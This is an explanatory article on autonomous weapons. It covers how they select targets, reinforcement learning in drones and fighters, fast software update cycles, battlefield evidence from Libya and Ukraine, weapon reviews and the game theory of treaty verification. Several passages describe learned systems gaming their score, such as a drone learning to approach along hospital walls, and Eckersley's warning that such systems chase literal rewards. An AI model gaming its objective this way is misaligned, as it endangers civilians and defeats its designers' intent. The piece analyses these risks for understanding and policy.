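# Autonomous weapons: rapid improvement without regulation, and unpredictable behaviour in systems that learn

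## What autonomous weapons and learning systems are

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Simple ones have existed for a long time, including naval mines and warship guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles. Two concerns recur in debate about the newer ones. The first is that, without binding rules, they could become sophisticated faster than law, testing and military practice can adapt. No treaty deals with autonomous weapons as a class, and the UN conference that might have opened negotiations on one ended in November 2026 without a mandate to do so, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The second concern is that military software trained by reinforcement learning may act in combat in ways its makers did not foresee. Engineers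 already train some military software with this method, in which a system learns by trial and error to favour actions that earn a higher numerical score.

Rapid improvement without regulation and unpredictable behaviour in systems that learn are separate issues, though people often confuse them. A manufacturer could double a missile's range, cut its price by 90% and ship a new version every month while its targeting still followed a short list of rules that any engineer could read. That weapon would improve fast but remain predictable. A laboratory could spend ten years developing a single combat pilot with machine learning, with regulators watching throughout, and still be surprised by what it did in its first real combat.

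### Who chooses the target

Most definitions resemble that of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes autonomous weapons as systems that "select and engage" one or more targets "without human intervention", where engaging means applying force. After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure heat, shape, speed, radar reflections or similar properties, and it strikes when the readings match a generalised "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore does not choose, and probably will not know, which specific object will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where it will happen.

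Suppose an infantry unit launches a small armed drone with a camera to attack supply trucks on a road ten kilometres away. The unit could run that sortie in four ways.

- Remote control: a pilot watches the video, steers, picks a truck and flies the drone into it.
- Human approval of each attack: the drone flies the route by itself and its software marks a truck on the operator's screen, but nothing further happens until the operator presses a key.
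- Human supervision with a veto: the software marks a truck and the attack goes ahead unless the operator cancels it.
- No human intervention: the unit loads a patch of map and a target profile, launches the drone and turns to other work. The drone strikes the first match it finds.

Only the sorties with a veto or with no intervention use an autonomous weapon, because in those the truck is destroyed if the operator does nothing, whereas a strike that needs approval doesn't go ahead. According to the ICRC, nearly all the autonomous weapons in service today have a person supervising them in real time, and militaries typically use them against missiles, radars and warships in places without civilians.

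A veto is useful only under certain conditions. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) listed awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a mechanism for intervening. If a drone closes at 25 metres a second on a truck that its software recognised from 150 metres away, the operator has six seconds to study a shaky picture and cancel the attack. If jamming cuts the radio link, the operator cannot cancel it, and the drone is no longer supervised.

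A drone that only navigates by itself is not an autonomous weapon in the ICRC's sense. Neither is one that "locks on" to a truck that a pilot has already picked and homes in after the link drops, but it would count as one if the software lost that truck and went looking for another. Ukrainian firms sell modules for the final stretch of an attack, as a defence against jamming. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) call this "last mile" autonomy and say that such weapons will often not be properly autonomous in use, though they remain capable of it.

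In September 2026, the 128 states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the main forum for talks on autonomous weapons, agreed on basic elements of a definition, according to the Italian Foreign Ministry (2026). In a United Nations transcript of the session, the chair explains that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers built it for. The chair also distinguishes between a particular formation that the attackers have identified themselves and a category of objects from which the system selects targets. The same drone could be ordered to attack "those three trucks at the ford", which the attackers have already identified, or "any truck in this valley", which leaves the selection to the drone.

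### Three kinds of software in one drone

These definitions do not require artificial intelligence, and mines have none. When a weapon does contain "AI", the label may refer to quite different things, and Wood and colleagues argue that a criticism of one military system often does not apply to another. The truck-hunting drone could contain at least three kinds of software.

Hand-written rules could keep an armed drone level, fly it from waypoint to waypoint, turn it back when the battery runs low and stop it from arming its warhead outside a set rectangle on the map. A programmer writes each rule, and another programmer can read it. Existing air-defence systems with autonomous modes mostly run on this kind of software.

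Image recognition software would interpret the camera's images. People collect pictures and label them "truck", "tank" or "bus", and training adjusts a large set of numbers, the model's parameters, until the output agrees with the labels. In flight, the software labels a patch of the picture as probably a truck. The South Korean firm Hanwha Aerospace makes an anti-tank missile, the Cheongeom, whose software was trained on more than 800,000 frames and can detect fixed targets without an operator in an emergency. Wood and colleagues point out that these frames would make less than ten hours of film at cinema speed, and question whether that is enough. The comparison gives a sense of scale but is a little harsh, since well-chosen stills vary far more than continuous footage, and they grant that the frames were probably chosen with care.

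Behaviour trained by reinforcement learning would control how the drone manoeuvres, including how low it comes in, when it swerves, and from which side it approaches a truck with a machine-gunner on the back. Nobody labels the right answers for these decisions, because nobody knows them. The system tries different actions, usually in a simulator, and a rule called the reward function scores the results. After a great many attempts the system has a policy, a learned rule that maps what it senses to what it does. Wood and colleagues give the example of Centaur, software from the German firm Helsing that flew a Saab Gripen E fighter, with a supervising pilot on board, in a test engagement against a second Gripen flown by a human pilot.

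The three fail in different ways. A hand-written rule fails when its author overlooked a case. An image recogniser may mistake a bus for a truck. A learned policy can fail even while performing skilfully. For example, the drone might learn to approach along the walls of a hospital, because buildings shielded it from fire in the simulator and the score did not distinguish hospitals from other buildings. The concern about unpredictable behaviour therefore applies most strongly to some autonomous weapons and hardly at all to others. It also applies to some weapons that are not autonomous, since a flight controller trained by reinforcement learning could be used in a drone whose every shot a human approves.

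### Frozen models and learning in the field

"Self-learning" is a troublesome word, because people use it for two different arrangements.

A frozen model is one whose training has finished and whose parameters no longer change in use. Every drone off the production line has the same parameters, and they are the same on its three-hundredth flight as on its first. The drone still reacts to what its camera picks up, so it can behave unexpectedly. But unless its designers built in some randomness, it will respond to the same inputs in the same way, and engineers who recover the recording can replay it to examine what the drone did.

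A system that learns in the field keeps changing its parameters after deployment, in response to what it encounters. A drone that misses two trucks on Monday, for example, flies on Tuesday with different parameters. By autumn, a weapon differs somewhat from the version that passed its tests in spring, and two drones from the same batch may no longer have the same parameters.

Reinforcement learning is a method of training, and a system trained that way may or may not keep learning once it is deployed. Helsing's claim that Centaur could learn "decades of virtual air combat experience" in 24 hours concerns practice in simulation, and engineers can freeze the resulting policy before the aircraft takes off. An image recogniser trained without reinforcement learning could still keep adjusting itself over the battlefield. A sensible middle course is for engineers to bring the recordings home, retrain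 the model in a workshop and load the new version onto the drones. Each version stays fixed while in use, and someone has the chance to test it first.

Lawyers treat learning in the field as the harder case. In a 2026 paper, the ICRC singles out machine learning whose functioning can change after an attack has begun, because the weapon may then apply force in circumstances the user did not foresee. It considers that such weapons would probably be indiscriminate by nature and therefore already unlawful. The CCW's group of governmental experts (GGE on LAWS) uses narrower wording in its *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft that would have states ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its "mission parameters" without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". Mission parameters presumably means things like the area, the duration and the type of target. All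 of those could stay the same while a drone's learned parameters changed, altering how it distinguishes a truck from an ambulance. The draft does not settle whether that would be allowed.

Some definitions of "autonomous" go further and require such change. France has reserved the term for weapons that can change their own rules of operation, which would exclude every frozen version of the truck-hunting drone.

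### Predictability and reliability

Reliability is how often a system succeeds, and predictability is how well people can foresee what it will do in given circumstances. The ICRC drew this distinction in its 2019 paper, adding that reliability is a worry with any complex machine, while predictability is a particular problem with autonomous ones. The distinction is easy to forget when a test report gives a single percentage.

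A newer version of the drone could be more reliable than the older one but less predictable. In 1,000 sorties, the older drone might fail 20 times, always in fog, which was present on 40 of the sorties. The newer one might fail only 10 times, but nobody can work out what those failures had in common. The newer drone fails half as often, but a commander with the older one can ground it in fog, give up 4% of the sorties and expect almost no failures. A commander with the newer one can't prevent its failures this way, because nobody knows which sorties to cancel.

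That commander also cannot rely on the failure rate staying at 1%, because the figure is an average over the conditions the sorties happened to include. If the hidden trigger turns out to be wet tarpaulin at dusk, a rainy week could push the rate far higher. The risk is worse when many identical drones fly together, because they can all fail at once. Suppose the unit launches 100 at a time. If failures are independent, a 1% rate means losing about one drone per launch. If all the drones share a trigger, the same average could come from 99 perfect launches and one in which all 100 drones are lost or sent at the wrong vehicles.

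The ICRC distinguishes two kinds of predictability, which are knowing the process by which a system works and knowing the outcome. The outcome of using any autonomous weapon is somewhat unpredictable because the weapon's surroundings trigger it. For example, a unit that sends a rule-based drone into a valley knows that the drone will strike the first vehicle hotter than a set temperature, but not which vehicle that will be. If the drone uses machine learning instead, the process is also uncertain because the unit can no longer state the rule it follows.

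The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, an advocacy paper from June 2026, puts particular blame on "non-deterministic AI", meaning software that can give different outputs for the same input. That emphasis seems slightly misplaced, because a model with fixed parameters can be deterministic and still unpredictable. A battlefield almost never presents exactly the same input twice, and nobody can tell from a model's millions of parameters what output a new input will produce.

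### Where the concerns were voiced

The concern about speed reached a wide public in July 2015, when the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh announced an open letter at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, helped to organise the letter. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and more than 11,000 other people among the signatories by the following day. The total later passed 34,000.

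The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) used the example of armed quadcopters that search for and kill people who meet pre-defined criteria, and excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones. The signatories put the deployment of autonomous weapons "within years, not decades". They argued that a global arms race was virtually inevitable if any major military power pushed ahead. Because the weapons need no costly or rare raw materials, they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap to mass-produce and sure to reach the black market. The signatories called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Their concern was with weapons that work as intended, and the letter does not mention malfunction or unexpected behaviour.

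Three years later, Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, raised the other worry, about unpredictable behaviour in systems that learn. He wrote mainly for the defence community, after Google, under pressure from its employees, had said in the summer of 2018 that it would not continue its work for the US military's drone programme beyond the existing contract. *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage* (Eckersley, 2018) describes four dangers of military AI. Enemies can fool machine-learning systems, and they can also hack them. A third danger, which Eckersley ranked as the greatest, is that interactions between rival automated systems can start or escalate a war by accident. The fourth, which has its own heading, is that reinforcement learning systems have "unpredictable dynamics".

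Eckersley distinguished reinforcement learning systems from other neural networks because they produce their own data by interacting with an environment, rather than training on curated examples. Eckersley wrote that they tend to pursue their literal score at the expense of what their designers wanted, and that they could behave badly in conditions they had not trained for, such as rare weather, changes in how people dress or act, or an enemy feeding them strange sensor data. Their successes up to then had come in games such as Go and Dota 2, which have fixed rules, unlike battlefields. Eckersley concluded that militaries should not deploy such systems at all until significant breakthroughs made them robust and predictable in a complex and hostile world.

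## Why autonomous weapons can improve quickly

The concern about how quickly autonomous weapons could improve rests mostly on the fact that armies can upgrade them by changing their software. For example, an army can load a new file onto drones it already owns so that they recognise trucks under camouflage nets, and copying that file costs almost nothing. Giving tanks thicker armour, by contrast, requires rebuilding them.

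### The improvement cycle

Suppose 200 truck-hunting drones fly in the first half of March, and 60 miss because the enemy has started draping nets over its trucks. One round of the improvement cycle would go roughly like this.

1. Data: the unit sends home its video of the netted trucks, and people mark where the truck is in each picture.
2. Retraining: engineers train the image recogniser on the old and new pictures together, then check the result on pictures they held back.
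3. Update: technicians load the new version onto the drones in the storeroom. The airframe, camera and chip stay the same.
4. Use: in the second half of March, the drones find netted trucks again.
5. Countermeasure: the enemy notices and parks plywood trucks along the road as decoys.
6. New data: the unit collects video of plywood trucks, and the engineers start over.

If the policy is trained by reinforcement learning, engineers can do much of this without waiting for the enemy. They can add a new kind of opponent to the simulator and let the system practise against it. Either way, the model does not have to learn during flight.

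Ukrainian companies train their models on data from the war. They gather footage from their own combat operations and from social media, and the military lets them train on filtered parts of its much larger collection, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Foreign firms also get access. In May 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, met the head of the US software company Palantir and said afterwards that partners could train their models on real data from the war, according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026).

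Retraining is quick because the models are small. CSIS found that Ukrainian firms prefer small models and small datasets, which suit cheap chips, and that they build on open-source computer vision software. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) lists Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek among the open models that Russian developers adapt, though these are mainly language models and presumably help more with staff work than with steering a drone. The Russian manufacturer Kronshtadt offers retraining as a product. Its Mushtra-E system takes in a unit's own drone imagery, checks it, retrains the recognition software and sends out the new version, and one configuration is meant for tactical units in the field. Kronshtadt has a history of promising more than it delivers, so Mushtra-E is better evidence of Russian industry's goals than of current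 practice in Russian units.

The update step depends on ordinary electronics. Bondar counted 705 AI-related components that investigators had recovered from Russian unmanned systems, including processors, memory and sensors. More than half came from companies headquartered in the United States, and most were commercial parts. Chip companies improve such parts for civilian customers, and weapon makers benefit without paying for the research. Ukrainian firms package a chip, software and sometimes a camera into an autonomy module that fits many different drones. Weapons programmers can also use the same AI coding tools as everyone else. These tools probably shorten their work, but outsiders can't easily tell by how much.

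Radio jamming has pushed designers towards autonomy more directly than any of this. A pilot who steers by video needs a working link until impact, and a jammer near the target can break it in the last few hundred metres. Software that finishes the attack by itself makes the jammer useless at that stage. Designers can instead trail a fibre-optic cable behind the drone, but Bondar notes that the cable adds weight and reduces payload and endurance. Each side therefore has a reason to build drones that work without a link to an operator.

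The enemy's step in the cycle has also sped up. CSIS reports that either side can copy the other's hardware within weeks, and that Ukrainian firms encrypt their software to slow this down. In 2026, Ukrainian specialists opened Russian drones that had failed to explode and found that the code was unencrypted, so they could see what kinds of object the drones had learned to attack. A defender who knows that a drone targets propane tanks can cover the tanks.

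### What 26 updates a year would do

Suppose a drone misses 80% of the time, and each update removes 5% of the remaining misses. After *n* updates the miss rate is 80% × 0.95ⁿ, so how quickly the drone improves depends heavily on the length of the update cycle.

An update every two weeks adds up to 26 in a year. Since 0.95²⁶ is about 0.26, the drone's miss rate falls over the year to about 26% of its original value, from 80% to 21%, and its hit rate rises from 20% to 79%. A military with equally good engineers and updates, but which updates its weapons once every two years, would after two years have reduced the miss rate from 80% to 76%.

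That calculation leaves out enemy countermeasures. Suppose that after each update a countermeasure raises the miss rate by 5%. Each fortnight then multiplies the miss rate by 0.95 × 1.05, or 0.9975, and after a year the drone still misses 75% of the time. An increase of 5.3% each time would cancel the gain.

Countermeasures can also improve suddenly. If a new jammer or decoy doubles the miss rate, a side that updates its weapons every two weeks needs 14 updates, or about six months, to return to its earlier rate, while a side that updates every two years needs 28 years. The Australian Army Research Centre presumably has this in mind when it calls the ability to design, field, adapt and counter uncrewed systems quickly a core determinant of battlefield effectiveness. A military in such a contest may have to update constantly just to keep its weapons as effective as they were.

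Real updates do not each remove a steady 5%, because the easy gains usually come first and some updates make things worse. But the example does show that how fast a weapon changes is different from how fast it improves, though people often confuse the two. Against an active enemy, a drone may hit no more often in December than it did in January, yet be running software 26 versions removed from what its makers tested in January. The number of versions makes it hard to keep rules and tests up to date, even if the hit rate never changes.

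### Two fighter programmes

The clearest dated cases of fast development with machine learning come from fighter aircraft, in tests and not in war.

Helsing's Centaur software flew Saab's Gripen E over the Baltic Sea on 28 May and 3 June 2025 (Helsing, 2025). It performed the manoeuvres of a long-range missile fight and signalled to the pilot when to fire simulated weapons. According to Saab (2025), the third flight, on 3 June, set Centaur against a real Gripen D. To test how robust the software was, the team varied the starting distance and speed and sometimes switched off the command-system data (Saab, 2025).

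Helsing says the project went from conception to live flight in less than six months, though that depends a little on when conception was. The two companies had announced the project in Berlin on 6 November 2024, nearly seven months before the first flight (Jennings, 2024, *Saab, Helsing partner to get AI on Gripen E combat aircraft*). Marcus Wandt, the Saab test pilot who flew with Centaur, counted from when the team defined the combat scenario. Either way, this is very quick for a fighter, which can take years or decades to develop.

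Helsing claims that its AI can gain decades of virtual experience in as little as 24 hours. In TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025), Antoine Bordes, Helsing's vice president for AI, gave a figure of about 50 pilot years in a few hours. Running many simulations at once can explain this speed. If a pilot year means the roughly 200 hours that a fighter pilot might spend in the air, 50 pilot years is 10,000 hours, which 2,500 simulated fights running in parallel at normal speed would cover in four hours. However, this experience includes only the situations that the simulator can produce.

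These flights are good evidence that a team can quickly train a combat policy and put it into a front-line aircraft, but weaker evidence of how well the policy fights. Helsing describes Centaur's control of the aircraft as human-level, and Wandt said it was "not a given" that a pilot would beat an AI-supported opponent, but Helsing's announcement doesn't give the number of wins and losses.

Work on Centaur has continued, and Saab disclosed at a briefing on 30 October 2026 that it had also been training AI agents in-house and flying them on the Gripen E. Their tasks include denying an area to the enemy and assessing damage after a strike. AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026) dates the first of these flights to about two years earlier, while Felstead (2026), in *Saab unveils its AIFPA, working with its own AI agents*, dates it to 2025. Peter Nilsson, Saab's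 head of advanced programmes, said the agents were ready for operational use.

Saab has also changed the computers it trains on. Its older machines could train an agent well enough to deploy, but were too slow for continuous improvement. The company now part-owns a computing centre in Linköping with 1,152 Nvidia processors. AIN reports that the centre can run a one-hour test flight a billion times in the period the older set-up needed for 1,200 runs, which makes it over 800,000 times faster. Some of that difference presumably reflects how modest the older set-up was, but even a small fraction of the speed-up would cut a month of training to a few hours.

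The American case is the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew with the research agency DARPA. The team went from first installing AI agents to a dogfight against a human-flown F-16 in less than a year. In that time it changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights, according to Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. This is an average of nearly 4,800 lines per flight.

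The number of changed lines of code is a crude measure of improvement, because renaming one variable can alter hundreds of lines and a changed line is not necessarily better. It matters more that the software was flight-critical. Engineers normally change such software slowly because an error can crash the aircraft. The X-62A team could move faster because it could try out new behaviour in a digital test environment, and safety pilots on board could switch the AI off.

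By June 2025 the Air Force was converting more F-16s into test jets for autonomy under a project called VENOM, TWZ reported, with the lessons meant for a planned fleet of hundreds or even thousands of cheaper combat drones. The X-62A is a one-off experimental jet, whereas Saab used a version of a fighter already in production. The Gripen E keeps its mission software separate from the software that keeps it in the air, so engineers can replace the mission software without changing the flight software. If other manufacturers copy that design, the 2025 pace may become normal.

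### Automatic guidance in Ukraine

*Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Fedorov, by then a former minister, said in September 2026 that drones account for 95% of battlefield strikes. Figures like this measure what carried the explosive, though people sometimes quote them as measures of autonomy. A drone that a pilot steers into a truck by video counts towards the 95% just as much as one that finds the truck by itself.

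Most of the AI aboard drones in this war is used for terminal guidance, which means steering the drone over the last stretch towards a target that an operator has picked. These drones are the best evidence of how much difference an update to cheap hardware can make, although most of them are not autonomous weapons.

CSIS reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, so that a unit needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures come from interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, some of whom sell this technology, and they count a strike as successful if it lands within a "reasonable radius" rather than at a precise point on the vehicle. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, tells customers that its TFL-1 guidance module makes a drone four times more likely to hit, Defense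 One (2026) reported. The distance at which software can recognise a target has also grown, from 300 metres to an average of about a kilometre in combat.

In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year. Bondar estimated that the military's goal for 2025 was to have AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought, or about a million, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, dates the large-scale arrival of AI targeting to 2025 for short-range quadcopters and 2026 for longer-range fixed-wing drones. Ukraine also uses AI-assisted drones to shoot down other drones. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* gives these interceptors a success rate "as high as 95%", which is presumably the best case.

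The Molniya is a Russian fixed-wing drone made of foam and plywood, which volunteers first built in garages. The earliest version reportedly cost about $300, and the price rises to around $5,000 with better optics and a satellite link. The Lancet, an older and more polished Russian attack drone, costs about $50,000. Russian forces reportedly launched around 2,200 of the twin-engine Molniya-2 in September 2025, against about 400 Lancets. Every mass-produced Molniya has basic homing software. According to Bondar, once the operator locks on, the software follows a moving object that stands out from its background, but it cannot distinguish a tank from a tractor.

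### Drones that select their own targets

There is much less evidence on drones that choose their own targets, and the earliest comes from Libya. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts described an offensive near Tripoli a year earlier, in which forces supporting the UN-backed government routed those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces the passage. The panel wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", together with other loitering munitions, had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating troops. The panel added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

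The panel did not write that a machine had decided to kill someone, though many people took this as the first time that had happened. The word "or" leaves unclear which weapon struck whom. The Kargu-2 is a Turkish quadcopter that a person can fly by hand or that can steer itself by machine vision. The passage describes how the weapons were programmed, but does not show that one of them picked a target while steering itself. A second passage mentions "significant casualties" among Haftar's troops after the combat aircraft and the autonomous systems together had harassed them. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) therefore refers to a "possible use" of autonomous weapons.

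The next claim concerns Ukraine in 2024 but surfaced only in June 2026. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, told New Scientist that ten quadcopters had flown towards Russian positions near Chasiv Yar with no connection to an operator and orders to attack whatever they found. He said that people later flew other drones to the area and saw that the ten had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed this. UNITED24 Media calls Kokhanovskyy's statements the only evidence for these deaths and says Ukraine's defence ministry still requires a human to verify targets.

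The evidence is stronger for Russia. Bondar judges that it has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, which carries a warhead of up to 3 kilograms over 40 to 60 kilometres. Ukrainian analysts who took apart intercepted V2Us found a computer that could run recognition software but none of the parts an operator would need to control the drone. In combat, V2Us flew through jamming, appeared to select targets and moved in loose groups, apparently by recognising markings painted on one another.

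According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, about six Molniya drones with no antennas and no radio signals approached a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. One exploded and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Inside drones of this type, investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials believe that an operator had set the petrol station as the destination and that the software would pick the final target, such as a propane tank, on arrival.

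The missing antenna rules out a remote pilot, but a cruise missile also flies to fixed coordinates without a pilot. The minicomputer could serve many purposes, as Nvidia told the newspaper. The code is the best evidence, because Ukrainian specialists say they could tell from it what kinds of target the drone had learned to recognise. But their account comes from one side in the war, and the reporters photographed the modules in two other drones, not in the one that killed three people. If their account is right, the drone was an autonomous weapon, because a person chose the place but the software was to choose the target.

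The Insider reports that the drone failed to get round a building near the petrol station and exploded before it reached any target it had selected, so poor target selection does not seem to have caused the deaths. Several outlets, including Semafor in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), called these the first deaths of their kind. That is doubtful, because Bondar had already written in April that the V2U had caused civilian casualties.

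Neither side publishes how many of its drones work without an operator. Ukrainian officials say that Russia has tested such drones over Zaporizhzhia since May 2026 and sends them in waves. Fedorov has said that Ukraine is testing systems that select their own targets in Crimea, with no reported deaths so far. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, thinks hundreds or thousands could plausibly operate within the next few years, but agrees that they do not yet dominate the battlefield. The accounts of the V2U and the Molniya describe image recognition, not behaviour learned by trial and error. The war so far therefore provides evidence about how quickly autonomous weapons can improve, but little about the unpredictability of reinforcement learning.

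### What slows the cycle

Jamming favours drones without a radio link, but these drones send no video home. The jamming that encourages autonomy therefore also leaves less data for the first step of the cycle. According to Kokhanovskyy, people learned what the ten quadcopters had hit only by sending other drones to look. When a drone misses in enemy territory, the enemy gets the wreck and the unit that launched it may learn nothing.

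Some data is scarce no matter how good the data link is. Thousands of sorties will produce plenty of pictures of trucks on muddy roads, but very few of a truck full of wounded men or of a driver waving a white shirt from the cab. Retraining every two weeks on the common cases does little to improve performance on the rare ones. Engineers can simulate rare events, but only those they have thought of.

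Software updates cannot remove physical limits. According to CSIS, Ukrainian developers advance in small steps partly because sensors malfunction in harsh weather and some targets move fast or hide under camouflage. Range depends on engines and batteries. The first Molniya reached 30 to 40 kilometres, and a version with a second engine reached 80. To make a V2U that could stay up longer for reconnaissance, Russian engineers replaced the warhead with batteries.

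Mass production is another hurdle, and manufacturers have had mixed results. The Molniya drone went from first reported use in May 2024 to thousands of launches a month in well under two years, after the Russian state paid to expand production. Other projects have stalled, and a company's announcement of an autonomous swarm is weak evidence of a working one until someone recovers the hardware. In 2021 Kronshtadt presented a large drone that would command a swarm of up to ten smaller ones. By 2024 the company had an updated airframe but no verifiable swarm, and a year later industry observers expected it to go bankrupt.

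Soldiers also have to learn the new version. This has become easier with simple drones, and CSIS found that training on autonomous functions takes between 30 minutes and a day. An air force needs longer. Saab says its own fighter agents are finished, and the remaining delay is the time Sweden's procurement agency and air force need to adopt them. Nilsson estimated that this would take "months, or single digits of years", which could easily be longer than it took to get Centaur into the air.

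## Why regulation has not kept pace

Slow procurement holds autonomous weapons back somewhat, and law has held them back less. Existing law does regulate them, however. International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, applies to every weapon regardless of its software. An army that uses a drone to hunt trucks must still distinguish civilians from combatants, call off an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain, and take feasible precautions. If the drone destroyed a school bus, the army could not defend itself by arguing that no treaty mentions drones.

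Autonomous weapons are subject to some regulation, but states have not agreed on limits specific to autonomy, such as how long a weapon may search for targets without human supervision. They also have no way to check whether a rival would keep to such limits.

### Weapon reviews

The closest thing to a licensing system is the weapon review, in which a state checks whether it can lawfully use a new weapon before using it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to conduct this review whenever they study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon. More than 170 states are parties, including Russia, China and Ukraine. The United States, India, Israel and Turkey are not, though the United States has reviewed its weapons under its own rules since the 1970s.

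In a review of the truck-hunting drone, lawyers would ask the engineers what the camera can distinguish, how often the software mistakes a bus for a truck, and where the army intends to fly it. They might approve it for an empty desert road and refuse it for a town. Such a review can block a weapon or restrict its use, but each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result, and no outside body inspects the work. Two states could review identical drones and reach opposite conclusions without either breaching Article 36.

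Software updates make legal review harder. Article 36 covers "new" weapons but does not define when new software makes an old weapon a new one. If lawyers review all of a drone's 26 versions a year, they slow the updates down, and if they review only the first, their approval soon applies to software that is no longer in use. They could reasonably repeat the review when an update changes what the drone recognises or how it attacks, and skip it for minor changes such as a fix to the battery gauge. States have not agreed on any such rule. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, the American delegation said the review of modified weapons was a topic that needed more time, and the French delegation listed it among the elements still missing, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

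The general rules also leave much to judgement. They require feasible precautions, but competent lawyers could disagree about whether that allows a drone to search five square kilometres for ten minutes or 500 square kilometres for three days. The ICRC holds that existing law restricts autonomous weapons but "does not provide all the answers".

### The incentive to race

Suppose two rival states, A and B, must each choose whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons ("restrain") or develop them without limits ("race"). The table gives invented values for each outcome, with A's value first.

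| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B shows restraint, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by also showing restraint. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by showing restraint. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had shown restraint. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Fear of being the only one to show restraint is enough to make a government race, even if it is not aggressive.

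Inspection can change the outcome. Suppose both states have promised restraint and A is thinking about cheating. With probability *p*, B detects the cheating and starts to race as well, which leaves A with 1. Otherwise A gets 4. On average, cheating is worth *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 4, or 4 − 3*p*, while keeping the promise is worth 3. A therefore keeps its promise only if *p* is greater than one in three. Inspection does not have to be very reliable to meet this standard. If inspectors caught half of all cheating, it would be worth 2.5 on average, less than the 3 A gets by keeping its promise.

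The chance of detection needed to sustain a treaty depends heavily on how much a state expects to gain by racing alone. If racing alone were worth 10 instead of 4, the chance of detection would have to exceed about 78%. If it were worth less than 3, the states would need no inspectors. A general who convinces the government that autonomy will decide the next war therefore makes a treaty harder to sustain, even if the general is wrong.

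False alarms also raise the chance of detection needed to deter cheating. Suppose inspectors wrongly accuse A one time in five when it is innocent, and the accusation also sets off a race. Keeping the promise is then worth only 2.6, so the chance of detection must exceed 47%.

Good inspection is not enough to end an arms race between two states, because whichever state stopped first would see its payoff fall from 1 to 0. They have to stop together, which a treaty can arrange but separate national policies mostly cannot.

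### Why cheating is hard to detect

Even a one-in-three chance of detecting a violation would be hard to achieve, because a supervised drone and an autonomous one may be physically identical. During the Cold War, satellites could count missile silos, which are large and stay where they are. A programmer can remove a drone's wait for an operator's approval in minutes, and technicians can load either version of the software on the morning of a sortie. Inspecting the code therefore shows only how the drone would have behaved on the day of the inspection.

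Inspectors could sometimes prove a breach from a weapon's hardware, but they could hardly ever prove compliance. The parts missing from the Russian V2U suggest that it works without an operator. The presence of an antenna is much weaker evidence that an operator is in control, since software can ignore a working radio.

States also have a legitimate reason to keep inspectors away from their drones' code. A foreign inspector could learn from the code what the drones will attack, as Ukrainian specialists did from unexploded Russian drones, and might share that information.

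The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial solution to this in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). The control station would record each attack, including the video and the operator's command, and compute a cryptographic hash of it, a short string that changes if anyone alters the record. The state would keep the record secret and give only the hash to a treaty body. If somebody later questioned an attack, the state could produce the record, and inspectors could confirm that it matched the hash.

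Keeping a record of each attack would let a state show that a person had ordered a particular strike without revealing how its software works. It would not uncover a fleet of autonomous drones in a warehouse, because drones that have not attacked anything would not appear in the record. It also would not show how carefully the operator had looked before ordering a strike, so the record would appear in order even if the operator had pressed the key after half a second.

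### Cutting corners to stay ahead

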